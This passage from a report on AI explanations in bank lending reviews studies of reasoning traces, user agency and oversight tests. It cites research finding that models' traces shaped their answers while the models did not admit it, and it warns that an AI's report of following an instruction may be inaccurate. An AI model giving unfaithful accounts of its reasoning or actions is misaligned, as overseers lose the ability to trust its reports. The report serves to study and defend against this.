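| Nothing | 60% | 54% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75% | 54% | 57% |
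| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% | 64% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 72% |

Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support. They conclude that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people shown traces accepted more right answers than people shown only the answer, and no more wrong ones. Their overall accuracy (60.4%) matched that of people shown two-sided arguments. People shown two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, so these arguments are worth testing on risky files. However, each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a difference of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

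People rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, even though a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote it after R1 had answered. They gave the lowest rating to the trace, the only text that came from R1's own work on the problem. Asking officers will therefore not reveal whether an explanation shows how the system works.

The format of the reasoning may also affect how well people find errors. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, recruited 50 people through university classes and showed them reasoning about the same problems in six formats, with errors planted in some of the texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, people located 95% of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 8% of the sound texts. When a plan came before the steps that carried it out, they located 57%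 of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 19% of the sound texts. Yet 13 people liked the planned format best, compared with 11 for plain steps.

A difference of two people is hardly a preference for planning, so it gives little support to the mismatch Lim and colleagues see between preference and performance. A more cautious conclusion is that liking a format revealed little about how well it exposed errors. Each person judged each format only once in the error task, so the percentages are rough. Every final answer was also correct before the researchers planted errors, so the experiment tested proofreading more than deciding whether to follow advice.

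Another option is to let users ask the system questions, but this can have a similar drawback. According to *Watching AI Think* (2026), He and colleagues found that conversational explanations in a loan-approval task improved understanding and trust more than traditional ones did, but also increased overreliance.

### Whether displayed reasoning is faithful

A reasoning trace can affect an answer without revealing everything else that affected it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into the traces of three models. The hints reduced the share of responses that included an expected item from more than 99% to about 26% or 44% for DeepSeek-R1, depending on the type of hint, and to less than 15% for the two Qwen models. The traces therefore influenced the answers. But as the title indicates, the models did not acknowledge this influence,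 so a user who asked why the item was missing could not rely on the reply.

Users may not see the trace. Palod and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show summaries instead. A summary is easier to read, but it can leave out the step that mattered, and someone who sees only the summary cannot tell whether it has.

The bank needs to know whether the written reasons include the facts that changed the recommendation. Engineers can test this without inspecting the model's internals by altering one fact in a file, such as the letter or the applicant's name, and running the model again. If a different name changes the recommendation but the reasons cover only income and repayments, they omit an important factor.

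### Giving instructions to a computer

People increasingly ask AI systems to carry out tasks instead of giving advice. An officer might tell a system to write to the other lender, collect the missing documents and update the file. She then has no recommendation to accept or reject, so her control depends on whether she can state what she wants, check how the system has interpreted it and correct mistakes before they have consequences.

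Didion and colleagues tested a very simple version of this situation and found that the feeling and the judgement of agency diverged. In their first online experiment, which analysed data from 35 people, a keypress caused a beep, a computer voice called out a direction, and a square moved that way. The second experiment, which analysed data from 47 people, was a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose points. Sometimes players chose the direction with an arrow key, and sometimes they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

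The researchers measured the feeling of agency through intentional binding, which treats a shorter perceived gap between an action and its result as a sign of agency. In the game, players judged the gap between their keypress and the computer's voice to be about 42 milliseconds shorter than expected, and the gap between the voice and the ghost's movement to be about 31 milliseconds longer, though the second figure was not significantly different from zero. Because the researchers adjusted the estimates for the gaps' true lengths in a way that centres the errors around zero, the evidence that people felt less agency over the outcome than over the computer's reply is stronger than the evidence that they felt no agency over the outcome.

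The researchers set players' actual control by letting them control the direction in one condition but not in the other, then measured how players felt and what they judged. Players' explicit judgments of whether they had caused the movement matched their actual control, but having a choice made no detectable difference to their time estimates. A questionnaire may therefore work well when the link between an instruction and its result is obvious. It is less certain to do so when someone types "deal with this application" and the system fills in 20 details they never mentioned.

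### Editing a system's assumptions before it acts

In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates*, Wang and Pushkarna (2026) tried to give users control over the details an AI adds to their requests. They worry that people who see a polished picture will adjust it instead of reconsidering what they wanted. Their system, the Proactive Co-Creator, therefore shows its interpretation of a request before it makes an image, story or video. For a request about a cat's party, it draws a diagram with solid borders around things the user mentioned and dashed borders around things it has added, such as a patio. Users can edit both. The system also asks questions with several possible answers, including "You Decide".

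Eight people from the researchers' institution, five of whom worked in AI research and engineering, tried it for 30 minutes after a short demonstration. They rated its effect on a scale from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 meaning no change. The averages were 4.09 for sense of agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. All eight said the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual AI tools did.

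The participants' comments help explain why the ratings differed. One designer said the questions "illustrated for me the things I didn't think through". Another participant chose from the system's options at every stage and ended up unsure whether the result was what they had originally wanted. Offering choices can therefore make people feel more involved while still directing them towards the system's ideas.

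This study measured only how much control participants felt they had. It had no control group, and participants compared the system with their memories of other tools. Wang and Pushkarna chose subjective measures because, they argued, felt agency cannot be calculated from how the user and the AI divide the work. That is reasonable for studying feelings, but the software is also well suited to measuring actual control. Researchers could record each edit, check whether the final image reflects it, and compare that image with what the system would have made without the edit.

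The comparison is necessary because the "beliefs" on the screen come from a text model that interprets the request and writes the diagram, not from inside the image generator. After the user edits the diagram, a text model combines the changes into a new request for the image generator. The diagram can still be useful, but only if the new request preserves the edits and the image reflects them.

When an AI generates the work, the output may also be the user's only evidence for judging it. *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), on novices who make charts by giving instructions to an AI, points out that they must use the chart itself to check how the AI interpreted the data. If the AI has left out half the customers, a tidy chart will not show the omission. The user needs independent evidence, such as a count of the rows in the original data.

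### Tests that older explanations did not require

A table of attributions can mislead, but it can't invent the contents of a letter or give a false account of a task. If the bank uses a language model to recommend decisions or act on instructions, it should add these tests to the ones it already runs:

| Test | What the bank does | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Runs the same file ten times | The recommendation or the main reasons change |
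| Factual accuracy | Compares every statement with the file | The text contains something that the file does not support |
| Disclosure | Changes one fact and runs the file again | The recommendation changes, but the reasons never mention that fact |
| Opposite case | Has the model write reasons for both decisions | Officers find the reasons for the wrong decision just as convincing |
| Curiosity | Counts how often officers open documents with and without the text | They open fewer when they have the text |
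| Timing | Records a decision before and after officers see the reasons | Confidence rises but accuracy does not |
| Intentions | Plants a wrong assumption in the system's plan | Officers miss it, or the system ignores their correction |

The accuracy test has to cover whole explanations because small error rates add up. Suppose each explanation contains four factual statements, each with a 98% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, about 8% of explanations contain at least one error. An officer who handles 40 files a day would see about three such explanations daily.

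The disclosure test needs a baseline, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose the bank takes 100 files with a letter that disputes an entry, and removing the letter changes the recommendation in 30 of them. Running the unchanged files again changes the recommendation in six, so roughly 24 of the 30 changes are due to the letter. If the original reasons leave out the letter in 18 of the 30 files, only about six of those could be due to chance.

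The bank can copy the design of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) for its timing test. People solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer and finally an explanation, and could revise their answer along the way. Their accuracy improved when they saw the AI's answer but levelled off after the explanation, while their confidence rose only after the explanation. If officers show the same pattern, the explanations are making them more confident without improving their decisions.

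The intentions test should use a task with a consequence that the bank can check. An officer might tell the system, "Ask the other lender to confirm the fault, and don't refuse the loan before it replies." The bank could plant the assumption that no reply within three days means refusal, then count how many officers notice and change it. It would also use a practice copy of the file to see what the system does on the fourth day. The bank should take the result from the software's log of actions, rather than from the system's message that it has followed the instruction, because a language model writes that message too.
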